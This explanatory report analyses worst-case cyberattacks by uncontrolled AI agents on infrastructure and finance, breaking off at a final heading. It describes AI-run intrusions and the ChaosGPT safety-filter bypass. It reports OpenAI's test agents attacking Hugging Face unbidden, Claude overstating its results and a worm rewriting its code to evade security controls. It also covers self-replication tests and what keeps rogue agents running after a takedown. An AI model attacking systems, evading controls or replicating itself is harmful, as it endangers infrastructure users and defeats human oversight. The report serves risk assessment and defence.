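# Worst-case attacks by uncontrolled malicious AI on critical infrastructure and finance

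## What uncontrolled AI in malicious hands would mean

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools, which let it plan and carry out many steps towards a goal. People with harmful aims can use AI agents to attack computer networks, including those that support critical infrastructure, meaning power, water, health care, payments and other services whose failure would seriously harm a society. In the worst cases that analysts consider, the people who launched such an attack cannot or will not stop it.

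Such a system is often called "rampant AI" or "rogue AI". The first term has no technical definition, and writers use the second for very different things. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), a short opinion piece, discusses both an AI agent that deleted a Meta researcher's emails against her orders and the prospect of an AI takeover. A term that covers both doesn't help much in judging the danger to a power grid.

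### The vocabulary of an attack

Many attacks on computers start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its settings that an attacker could use. An exploit is a method or program that uses the vulnerability to gain access or control. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, point out that finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits take different skills. In 2025 the leading AI models were already strong at finding vulnerabilities but weak at writing exploits; in 2026 their exploit writing improved sharply. A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. Patches tend to come late, which gives attackers time to act, because the software's maker has to learn of the flaw and write the update, and users then have to install it.

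A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines under common control, which its operators often use to send spam or flood a website with traffic.

Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. An attack that reaches these systems can cut off a water supply, while one that wipes an office computer destroys data. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot switch it off. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can at least close an attacker's account.

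### Intent and control

Two separate questions give a more usable definition than "rampant" does. Does a human being intend the harm? And can anyone stop the system?

Researchers mostly separate harm that people cause with AI from harm that AI systems cause on their own. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, puts misuse by malicious actors in one category and the agents' own mistakes and misalignment (pursuing something other than what people wanted) in another. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how investigators might detect an AI system outside human control, leaves out systems that human attackers direct. This division is sensible, but an attack that a person launches and no one then controls fits both categories.

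Loss of control means that nobody, including the operator (the person or group that launched the AI agent or the attack), can reliably stop or redirect an AI system. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, similarly describes it as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control. If an operator loses contact with an AI agent but the company hosting the model can shut it down, control has not yet been lost. It is also not a loss of control if the operator could stop the attack but refuses. The victims suffer the same harm, but police who find the operator can still end the attack.

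Put together, the two questions separate four cases.

The most familiar kind of attack is one that its operator supervises. In a 2025 espionage campaign, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's AI model Claude, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*. Arrests, account closures and diplomatic pressure can all be used against such an attack because a person is still giving orders.

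An operator can also release an attack that they cannot recall. The 2017 WannaCry worm, which used no AI, is a precedent. It encrypted files on about 230,000 machines and stopped after seven hours only because an outside researcher discovered an accidental kill switch in its code.

In another case, an attack does more harm than its malicious operator wanted, or does something else. A Ukrainian cybercrime group released the Conficker worm in 2008 to build a botnet it could make money from. The worm infected around ten million machines and drew so much attention that, as Halstead and Righetti recount, the group never dared use it for a significant attack. AI agents could overshoot in more ways than a worm can, because they choose their own steps. An agent sent to extort money from a company might go on to attack a hospital that uses the same supplier.

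Finally, AI agents may attack even when no operator wants them to. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had not intended the attack. Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI did not discover it until about a week later.

A malicious operator's AI attack is uncontrolled if nobody can call it off or if it goes further than the operator intended. Supervised attacks are relevant because they can become uncontrolled in either way. Attacks without a malicious operator are relevant mostly as evidence of what AI agents can do and how long their owners may take to notice.

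### ChaosGPT and the idea of unleashing an agent

The idea that someone might deliberately release a dangerous AI agent predates capable agents. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists "unleashing AI agents" as a form of malicious use, alongside bioterrorism and propaganda. It treats this separately from "rogue AIs", its term for the problem of controlling systems more intelligent than people. The paper argues that people could build agents with dangerous goals because an AI agent, unlike a hammer, can act on its goal without anyone wielding it.

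Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. An open-source project created it about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, by bypassing the model's safety filters. ChaosGPT collected material about nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. Hendrycks and colleagues considered it no more than a warning because it could not form long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

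That list of missing abilities has held up better than their account of motives. They named technologists who welcome AI as humanity's successor, workers who might resent losing their jobs to automation, and the roughly 3 percent of people they class as sociopaths or psychopaths. Very few people in any of these groups would ever launch an attack, so the size of the groups is a poor measure of risk. Researchers can measure the abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence published that February, found that AI agents still reliably failed on longer tasks and had been shown to persist against attempts to shut them down only in certain laboratory settings. It also found that the length of task AI agents could manage alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

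### Could states' cyber weapons escape their owners?

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, complain that Hendrycks and his co-authors, like most writers on AI safety, never explain how a system outside human control would go on to do large-scale damage. They offer a mechanism. It starts with a weapon that a state builds, a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and executes cyber operations, and it needs no superhuman intelligence. The argument has four premises:

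1. AI tools can already carry out every stage of a cyberattack, or nearly, except the last one, in which the attacker decides what to do with the access. The work left is mainly that of joining the tools together.
2. States want such weapons and will aim them at critical infrastructure, because the threat of cutting off electricity, fuel and water is a strong means of coercion. Smaller powers in particular may want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates without human input after an enemy has destroyed or isolated the government.
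3. Rivalry pushes states to field the weapons before they have finished testing them.
4. An escaped AI agent could copy itself and spread its parts over machines in many countries, and defenders could never be certain that they had removed all of it.

The argument depends mostly on the last premise. Dubber and Lazar compare a runaway tank or drone to an industrial accident because it needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, but software has no such supply line.

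They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a weapon of this kind, and they describe the part that would direct the whole operation as technically possible but not yet a reality. They also grant that running a large model across scattered machines is slow and awkward, which limits how fast it could respond and how well it could hide. They think well-resourced states might solve these engineering problems within a few years.

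At the end of 2026, the premise that states want to use AI in cyber operations is well documented, at least for the United States. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, an August 2026 analysis, lists Pentagon agreements with eight AI companies for use on classified systems and a presidential memorandum that lets private firms run cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under government control. The memorandum does not exclude AI agents, though it bars operations likely to cause death or serious injury. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, relays a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency use the company's restricted model Mythos for offensive work. Whether they took part in live operations is unclear. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, writing from inside the US Army, describe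 a "control deficit" in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, meaning that the technology is advancing faster than the means to deploy it responsibly. This lends some support to the premise about haste.

This does not show that states want a weapon they cannot recall. Most state cyber operations are for spying, which works best with tools that stay hidden and under control. Halstead and Righetti find no case of a state launching a worm purely to cause broad destruction around the world, and the reasons they give apply equally to AI agents. The damage can spread back to the attacker or its allies, other governments may retaliate, and the same scarce skills could be used for espionage. They allow that a state might decide differently if it were at war or had little left to lose diplomatically. The "dead hand" is the only design whose owner would deliberately give up control,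 and Dubber and Lazar base the idea on an analogy with nuclear deterrence and cite no existing programme.

Dubber and Lazar's answers to objections are uneven too. To the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision, they reply that network traffic follows strict, well-labelled formats, and that even simple worms such as WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage. But those worms were programs of a few hundred kilobytes that followed fixed instructions, so their spread is weak evidence that a large AI model could spread as far and still pursue its goal. They have a better answer to the objection that defenders would notice such large software moving across networks, which is that thieves in several large breaches took hundreds of gigabytes before anyone noticed. They also seem largely right to doubt an international ban, because cyber weapons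 are cheap and deniable, and a state that reveals an exploit to inspectors makes it worthless.

The best evidence for their conclusion is a leak caused by people rather than by software acting on its own. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the National Security Agency had developed, and within two months other states had used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya. If a state's attack agent leaked in the same way, it could pass to operators with fewer reasons for restraint than the government that built it. This could happen without a dead hand or an AI agent that can defend its own existence.

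### The worst case, the likely case and the scale of damage

A worst case assumes that the AI agents work and spread, that nobody can stop them, and that the backups fail. It describes the limit of what could happen without estimating how likely it is. Dubber and Lazar borrow a definition of catastrophic risk that explicitly covers events that would cause enormous losses but whose probability is low or unknown.

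Going by the record so far, the most likely AI-assisted attack, unlike the worst case, is one that somebody supervises and hopes to profit from. Just Security describes two examples. In a month-long operation against Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025, the attackers used Claude to help them take large amounts of data. In an August 2026 attack on Taiwan, AI agents reportedly did the work from first survey to theft. People started both operations for ordinary purposes, and the reported harm was stolen information.

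Four round figures for economic damage help distinguish scenarios that range from data theft to catastrophe. The historical reference points for these figures come from Halstead and Righetti. For the third figure, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 study from the same research organisation, GovAI, also worked out what a blackout would have to look like to cost that much.

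| Damage | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | WannaCry; also the economic threshold for catastrophic harm in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI |
| $10 billion | NotPetya |
| $100 billion | Plausible worst-case versions of those two worms; a US blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week; the level above which OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities |
| $1 trillion | By simple proportion, ten such blackouts; in practice, failures in several sectors or countries that last for weeks |

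Each step represents ten times as much damage as the one before, and more damaging attacks are harder to carry out. GovAI judges a $10 billion attack on the grid to be qualitatively easier than a $100 billion attack, which would cause about ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid so far. The worst case for a target can therefore be several steps above the likely case.

The figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. Published lists put losses from the 2004 worm MyDoom at $67 billion, which would make it several times worse than NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti think this is a substantial overestimate, since nobody can verify the number or explain how it was calculated. The scale also measures only financial losses. An attack that shut a few hospitals for a week could kill people and still cost too little to reach the lowest step.

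## How much of an attack AI agents can carry out alone

An intrusion into a computer network usually has four stages. First, the attacker looks for targets by learning what systems an organisation has and which look weak. The attacker then gets in, often with a guessed password or an exploit. Next, the attacker moves through the network towards the machines needed for the attack, collecting passwords and access rights on the way. Finally, the attacker acts on the goal, for example by copying files, locking them for ransom or switching something off.

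By the end of 2026, AI agents had carried out all four stages in real attacks, mostly against weakly protected systems and mostly to steal data. It is much less clear whether they could do the same to a well-defended network or to operational technology, and the worst cases depend on that.

### The attacks on record

Discussions of this question usually start with the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign of September 2025, which Anthropic detected on its own service. The attackers directed Claude at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The Blaze quotes Anthropic's description of the campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but people still chose the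 targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to break-in and decided what data to take. They also had to check the results, because Claude overstated what it had achieved. The security company ThreatDown regards such errors as a short-term obstacle.

The attack on Taiwan that became public in August 2026 took place over four days in early July. Most of the evidence comes from Dream, an Israeli security company that recovered 1,395 files generated during the operation. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, the attackers built their system from public AI models and open-source agent software. The system was a swarm, a set of many AI agents that pursue a shared goal and exchange information. Up to eight agents ran at once, each with its own target or technique. When defences blocked one route, the system searched published security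 research for others, ranked them by their chance of success and shifted its effort to the best. Separate agents rechecked each finding before the system treated it as confirmed. In the 2025 campaign, people had done this checking.

According to *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an analysis by another security company, Tenable, the agents started from a single government website, mapped 21 connected systems, took over more than 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Accounts of what happened next differ. Lagonsin writes that the operation moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. *Farming The Mainframe* (Exploring ChatGPT, 2026) describes only reconnaissance of these targets, and *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (Ynetnews, 2026), a Reuters report, says the agents scanned the nuclear agency for vulnerabilities.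 A cautious reading is that the agents probed the energy companies but may not have got inside. None of these accounts mentions any disruption to energy supplies.

Accounts also differ on how much the agents did alone. Egypt Independent's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes it was the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, prefers "near-autonomous", because people selected the targets, set the objectives, assembled the system and reportedly misled the AI model about the purpose of the work. Both could be right if Huang means the four days of intrusion and Surace means the preparation. However, Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of manual operations and AI agents, which suggests that people also did some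 of the hacking. Dream sells security to governments, and no other company has published an analysis of the files.

Researchers reported several smaller operations that summer:

- The security company Hunt.io found that hackers had used an autonomous agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry. The attackers had left hundreds of their files, including the agent's logs, open to the public while the intrusion was still going on, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*.
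- Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, described a lone operator whose agent looked for other known vulnerabilities by itself after its first attempts failed. Unit 42 saw a working end-to-end capability but "limited impacts". Tenable adds a detail that matters here, which is that the confirmed thefts of data came from break-ins the operator did by hand.
- An attacker that researchers call JADEPUFFER used an AI agent to break into a database and extort its owner.

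The operation that needed the least human work began on 25 September 2026. A hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks and succeeded at about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hacker did nothing more after launching the agents. The AI models cost about $5,000, or some $50 per successful breach. Nothing in the account suggests that the hacker could not have stopped the agents, so the attack was autonomous but involved no loss of control. The following month, another hacker's AI model broke into the accounts of 1.4 percent of users of the coding platform OpenCode and spent their money, in some cases as much as $1,700.

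Italy was one of two European governments that issued warnings in November. CSIRT Italia, the incident response team of Italy's cybersecurity agency, described AI agents that could compromise many systems within a few hours, as Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026) reports. The agency had found traces of such agents in attacks on Italian targets. Its director, Andrea Quacivi, told senior managers that the vulnerabilities in outdated systems could become "fatal" and needed fixing at once, according to Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026).

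*Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has confirmed five such attacks, four of which breached their targets. Three of the five targets were operators of critical infrastructure, and attackers breached two of those. There were no major outages. The NCSC has not named the victims, and nobody has established who was behind the attacks. Two days before it gave these figures, the agency had written that every known attack had succeeded, and it has not explained the difference.

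Five cases are few, but they came within days. Penta's *AI-powered cyberattacks* counts 145 reportable incidents at Swiss infrastructure operators in the second half of 2025, or five to six a week. Compared with that rate, three attacks by agents in a short period are noticeable, although they may be a single burst by one attacker.

The NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* describes attacks carried out "with the assistance of an AI agent", a phrase that doesn't specify how much a person did. It describes the tools as agents that independently look for vulnerabilities, choose how to attack, evaluate the results and plan the next step. The number of such agents accessible over the internet had almost doubled since October.

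### What agents do at each stage, and where they fail

Finding targets is the stage of an attack that agents are closest to carrying out alone, though people still choose whom to attack and why. The NCSC estimates that agents can often locate a vulnerable system in a fraction of the time a person would take, and one agent can survey hundreds of organisations.

Agents get in mainly through weak passwords, badly configured logins and known vulnerabilities that nobody has patched. The attackers in Taiwan used no previously unknown flaws, although their agents looked for some. According to Tenable, they downloaded sample code for the government's login system and reviewed it automatically, but none of the weaknesses they found led to a confirmed exploit. Florian Schütz, the NCSC's director, says that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw, but few large organisations have none. Still,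 ordinary precautions such as prompt patching and a second login step would have stopped much of what agents have done so far.

Moving through a network is harder because the agent has to keep track of what it has learned, what it has tried and which accounts it holds. According to TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of an operation and failed to recover from simple errors. Later cases suggest that agents have become better at recovering from errors. In the JADEPUFFER attack, the agent worked out why a step had failed and tried a corrected version within 31 seconds, which left almost no time for a human defender to react.

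What an agent can do at the last stage depends on the goal. Agents have copied personnel records, extorted a database's owner and spent strangers' money with the same skills they used to get in. Shutting down a power station or a water plant also requires understanding the physical process, and none of the operations above went that far. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, treats an autonomous attack on critical infrastructure from start to finish as still to come, and thinks that AI with this ability could be a new kind of superweapon.

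Industrial control systems have been protected partly by obscurity, because very few people understood them. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, thinks this protection is disappearing. He argues that attackers no longer need the expertise themselves if their agents can learn it, which would put such attacks within reach of groups a level below the most capable states. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), which carries his remarks, also reports that there was no evidence of AI in the 2026 attacks on small American water systems. Hultquist's argument is plausible, but it concerns what agents might know rather than anything they have done.

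### Controlled tests and Claude Mythos

Real attacks are a poor measure of what AI agents can do alone, because researchers mostly see attacks that succeeded or whose operators were careless. Tests avoid this problem but have to simplify real conditions.

The simplest tests measure one skill. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in software. The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43, according to TechInformed. The result was good news for defenders, since the contest rewarded repair, but it gave little evidence of whether an AI agent could carry out a whole attack.

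The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to measure how much of an attack AI agents can carry out alone. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from the first survey to full control, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

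The difference between 16 steps and 22 matters because small error rates compound over a long attack. An agent that gets each of 32 steps right 95 percent of the time and cannot retry would finish about 19 percent of its attempts (0.95³²). Raising that to 99 percent per step would let it finish about 72 percent. Real agents can retry, which improves their odds, but each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice them.

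The institute's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The scores therefore do not measure how Mythos would have done against a bank or a grid operator with a competent security team. They also date from April, and stronger models have appeared since, so they are better read as a minimum for what AI agents can now do than as the limit.

Mythos was also far better than earlier models at writing exploits. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos flaws in the Firefox browser and asked them to produce working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times. Anthropic also reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

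Because of these abilities, Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to a group of large technology and security companies, a bank and the maintainers of important open-source software, so that they could find and patch flaws before attackers got a comparable model. Restricting a model protects people only if defenders fix enough flaws in the meantime, and only until someone else releases a similar one.

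In July, a swarm of 32 agents running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Redis, a widely used database program, and built working exploits in 27 minutes. Fortuna (2026), who writes a security newsletter, notes that people dispute how autonomous the agents were, but considers this less important than the speed. Redis issued patches on 23 July. The case shows that some of the relevant skill had already reached open-weight models, but not that Kimi K3 matched Mythos overall, because finding flaws in one program is a narrower task than taking over a network. Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that the leading developers can put filters in front of their own models, but that the open-weight copies already in circulation will never have them.

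Attackers may not need the newest open-weight models. CBINEWS reports that University of Toronto researchers built a worm around an open-weight model published in 2025, and that the worm found known vulnerabilities and configuration errors in a corporate test network, adapted to them and moved from machine to machine by itself. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, concluded that people should worry less about frontier models than about models already on the market. Evidence from real attacks supports him for the poorly maintained systems he had in mind.

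### Why reported cases and crime statistics disagree

Two other findings seem to conflict with these operations and tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, and that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported". In the November 2026 Financial Times article *The AI cyber threat is already here*, the security company Orange Cyberdefense reviewed about 7,500 extortion cases from the first nine months of the year and found none that AI had run.

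Part of the explanation is that the Safety Report predates Mythos and every 2026 case described above. It did not count the 2025 espionage campaign as fully autonomous, because people had made the main decisions. The Taiwan attack might not meet that strict standard either. The September campaign is harder to exclude, because the hacker did no work after launching it, so the report is now out of date on full autonomy. Its finding on reliability has held up better, since the September agents failed at more than nine in ten of the sites they tried.

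A low success rate matters much less to attackers who don't need to hit a specific target. Someone who wants money or data from anybody can try 1,200 sites and be satisfied with getting into 100, but someone who wants to cut off the electricity in a particular city has to get into one of a handful of companies. So agents can already be useful to criminals while remaining unreliable for a planned attack on a chosen target.

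The extortion figures need a different explanation, since extortionists can tolerate frequent failures. They may have had little reason to change, because their existing methods work and breaking in is only part of the business, which also includes negotiating with victims and laundering the payments. Teruel predicted in July that hackers would spend the next few months using agents to make their existing operations cheaper and faster rather than trying new techniques. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, expected advanced AI to speed up and amplify existing threats more than to create new types of attack, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Monthly Cyber Threats Report* (2026). On this view, criminals use a good deal of AI, but as a tool, so this use doesn't appear in a count of attacks that AI ran itself.

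Timing probably matters too, because Orange's figures stop at the end of September, five days after the campaign against 1,200 websites began. They average about 830 extortion cases a month across all the world's groups, while that one hacker's agents got into about 100 companies in a few weeks. A breach is not yet an extortion, and one campaign is too few to extrapolate from, but the comparison gives some idea of how quickly the statistics could change if extortion groups adopted the same method.

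Investigators may also be missing cases. In Taiwan, in Thailand and in Unit 42's report, researchers learned what the agents had done by obtaining the attackers' own files. Victims normally see only the traffic, which Tenable says closely resembles legitimate security testing, and human hackers use the same techniques. Zero known cases out of 7,500 is therefore good evidence that AI-run extortion was rare, but weaker evidence that it never happened. It happened at least once, in the JADEPUFFER case. The published cases are also biased toward overstating the threat, because most come from companies that sell protection against such attacks and benefit commercially from frightening cases.

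Whether an agent can attack a critical infrastructure operator alone depends largely on how closely the operator resembles the 1,200 websites. CBINEWS reports that most of the American water systems attacked in 2026 were small community utilities whose controllers were reachable from the internet with default or weak passwords. An agent of the kind already in use could probably find and enter such a system without help. A large grid operator does not resemble those websites, and no public case shows an agent getting into one alone.

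## What keeps an attack running after its operator loses control

The hacker whose agents attacked 1,200 websites in September 2026 did no work after launching them, but the attack used about $5,000 worth of AI models. If the money had run out, the agents would have stopped. To keep running without anyone's support, an attack needs a model, computing power to run the model, money or a substitute for it, new machines to break into, and a way to survive attempts to remove it. Each of these needs also gives somebody a chance to stop the attack.

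### The five needs

An agent stops when it loses access to the model that makes its decisions. A company that hosts a model can monitor accounts and close suspicious ones, but an attack can continue until the company notices it. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

An open-weight model has no such off switch. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Anthropic has seen malicious users switch to open models after Claude's safeguards hindered them.

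A stolen model would be just as far beyond its maker's reach, and probably more capable, but it would be much harder to find hardware for. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of the leading companies' models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters would fill five terabytes. The University of Toronto worm described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) ran its model on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, about a sixtieth of that amount. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considers self-replication by a model as powerful as Mythos infeasible for now, because it needs so many resources. A thief would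 therefore have to keep such a model in a data centre, whose owner could switch it off.

The provider of a hosted model also supplies the computing power. Anyone who runs an open-weight or stolen model has to find their own, either by renting it from a cloud company, which can close the account, or by hijacking other people's machines. Hijacked machines are the hardest to take back because each may have a different owner who hasn't noticed anything wrong.

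An attack needs money only for what it can't steal. It has to pay for hosted models and rented computing, which gives banks and payment companies a chance to intervene. It can use stolen accounts instead, as in the October attack on OpenCode users, but only until the victim or the bank notices.

An attack needs new machines even to stay the same size, because owners keep cleaning, replacing and switching off the ones it holds. It gets them through weak passwords and unpatched vulnerabilities, which owners and software makers can fix. A few patches can be enough to stop an ordinary worm from spreading, because it carries a fixed set of exploits, but an AI agent can look for another way in. A stolen model would be the most dangerous of the three in this respect, because a more capable model can exploit more kinds of flaws.

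Whether an attack survives a takedown depends mostly on how many places it runs in. If all its agents use one company's model, that company can stop them all at once. No one can do that to copies of an open-weight model on hijacked machines, and Guan and colleagues point out that the surviving copies could break into cleaned machines again. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also says that a worm of this type could outlast its original attacker. It adds that familiar measures would still stop the worm from spreading: dividing networks into separate parts, cancelling stolen passwords, disconnecting infected machines and patching. Those measures protect the organisations that take them but do little about machines whose owners never act, and those machines could keep an attack running for a long time.

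### What 10,000 agents would cost

An ordinary worm is a small program that almost any machine can run, so each new infection costs the worm's operator almost nothing. AI agents need a large model for every decision, and those in the September campaign cost about $50 per successful breach. At that price, infecting the 230,000 machines that WannaCry hit would have cost $11.5 million.

Continuous operation is also expensive. If each agent uses $1 of computing an hour, 10,000 agents cost $240,000 a day, or about $88 million a year. Some states could pay that for years, but most criminal groups could not.

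The $1 is an assumption. Nolan describes an Anthropic experiment that gives a real price, though for a much smaller model. The researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, or $825 for the set. Giving each of 10,000 agents its own set would take 150,000 boxes, which would cost about $8.25 million. If the boxes last a year, that comes to about 9 cents an hour per agent.

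| Source of computing | Cost of running 10,000 agents |
|---|---|
| Rented, at an assumed $1 an hour | $240,000 a day |
| TV boxes bought and used for a year | About $22,600 a day, plus electricity |
| Hijacked TV boxes | Almost nothing, but the attack has to hold 150,000 boxes |

These figures are rough. The boxes ran the model slowly, so an agent on them would get less done in an hour than one on rented hardware. But several agents can share one copy of a model, which would lower all three costs.

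Hijacking machines removes the bill, but the attack then depends on finding suitable ones. A total of 150,000 machines is fewer than WannaCry infected and far fewer than Conficker's ten million, but those worms could use each machine by itself. In the Anthropic experiment, each machine held a different piece of the model, so losing one could stall the other fourteen. More powerful machines avoid this problem but are scarcer. In the Toronto test network, only 5 of 33 machines counted as having a graphics processor able to run the worm's model.

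Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that the need for models and computing is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". He is right about hosted models and rented computing. But Guan and colleagues are also right that an attacker who uses stolen computing pays nothing for each further infection. An attack that runs on hijacked machines is limited by the number of badly protected machines that can run a useful model.

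### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have tested whether AI agents can meet these needs by themselves. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made an early attempt with RepliBench, a set of tests that measures the component skills separately. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, seven leading models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out, but struggled to set up working copies of themselves on that computing power and to keep their access to it. AISI did not claim that a model able to do every component task could also do them all in sequence.

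In May 2026, the AI safety group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence by instructing agents to break into a server with one planted flaw, copy a complete AI model onto it and start the copy running (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. The best open-weight model succeeded in 33 percent, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and needed only one processor.

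The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, because their files stay on their makers' servers, so they installed an open-weight model instead. Closing the account of an agent that runs on a hosted model therefore does not remove any copies of an open-weight model it has already installed elsewhere.

Air and colleagues also gave an open-weight model a single instruction and let its copies continue without help. It spread through three more machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it. The researchers had made this easy by setting up the address of each next target in advance and giving every target a powerful processor and no defences. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jeffrey Ladish, one of the paper's authors, said the world was fast approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue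 AI. But in the same article, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

The Toronto worm had a harder task because it had to find its own way through a varied network. Guan and colleagues built a simulated company with 33 machines, including servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices, and released the worm on it 15 times for seven days each. The worm is designed so that copies on powerful machines run the model and make decisions for copies on weaker ones, but in these runs the researchers' own processors ran the model for every copy. The copies shared what they learned and divided up the targets. On average the worm took full control of 23 machines and installed working copies on 20, and in some runs it reached a seventh generation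 of copies. It also used three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training ended.

The worm gained full control of the target machine in 44 percent of its attempts. When it failed, it had usually chosen the right method but written faulty code. It copied itself to 88 percent of the machines it controlled. About 39 percent of attempts therefore produced a new copy, so a copy that attacked three machines would, on average, more than replace itself. But every machine in the test had at least one vulnerability. If only one in 20 did, and the worm otherwise performed as well, a copy would have to try more than 50 machines to replace itself, and each failure would give somebody another chance to notice.

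The claim that the worm can run entirely on stolen computing rests on two separate experiments. The researchers used the shared pool in the main runs because they had only 30 processors. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 69 percent of 32 attempts. Both results are convincing, but no single run combined them over seven days. The simulated company also had no antivirus software or active defences, which made the worm's task easier. However, the worm was limited too, because the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding and its model dated from 2025.

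Guan and colleagues also saw the worm rewrite its own code a few times to get around security controls on the machine it was using, although nobody had instructed it to modify itself. The researchers had placed the experiment's containment controls outside the machines the worm could reach.

Anthropic's experiments, published in October, concern much cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps of replication on household devices but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process, reaching all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2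 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. The objection about instructions matters little for malicious use, because an attacker would give the same ones. The missing passwords matter more, because they meant the experiment tested copying and installation but hardly tested breaking in, which the Palisade and Toronto experiments did test. Across the three sets of experiments, agents have done everything a self-sustaining attack needs, but only on undefended machines.

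### Amodei's botnet warning

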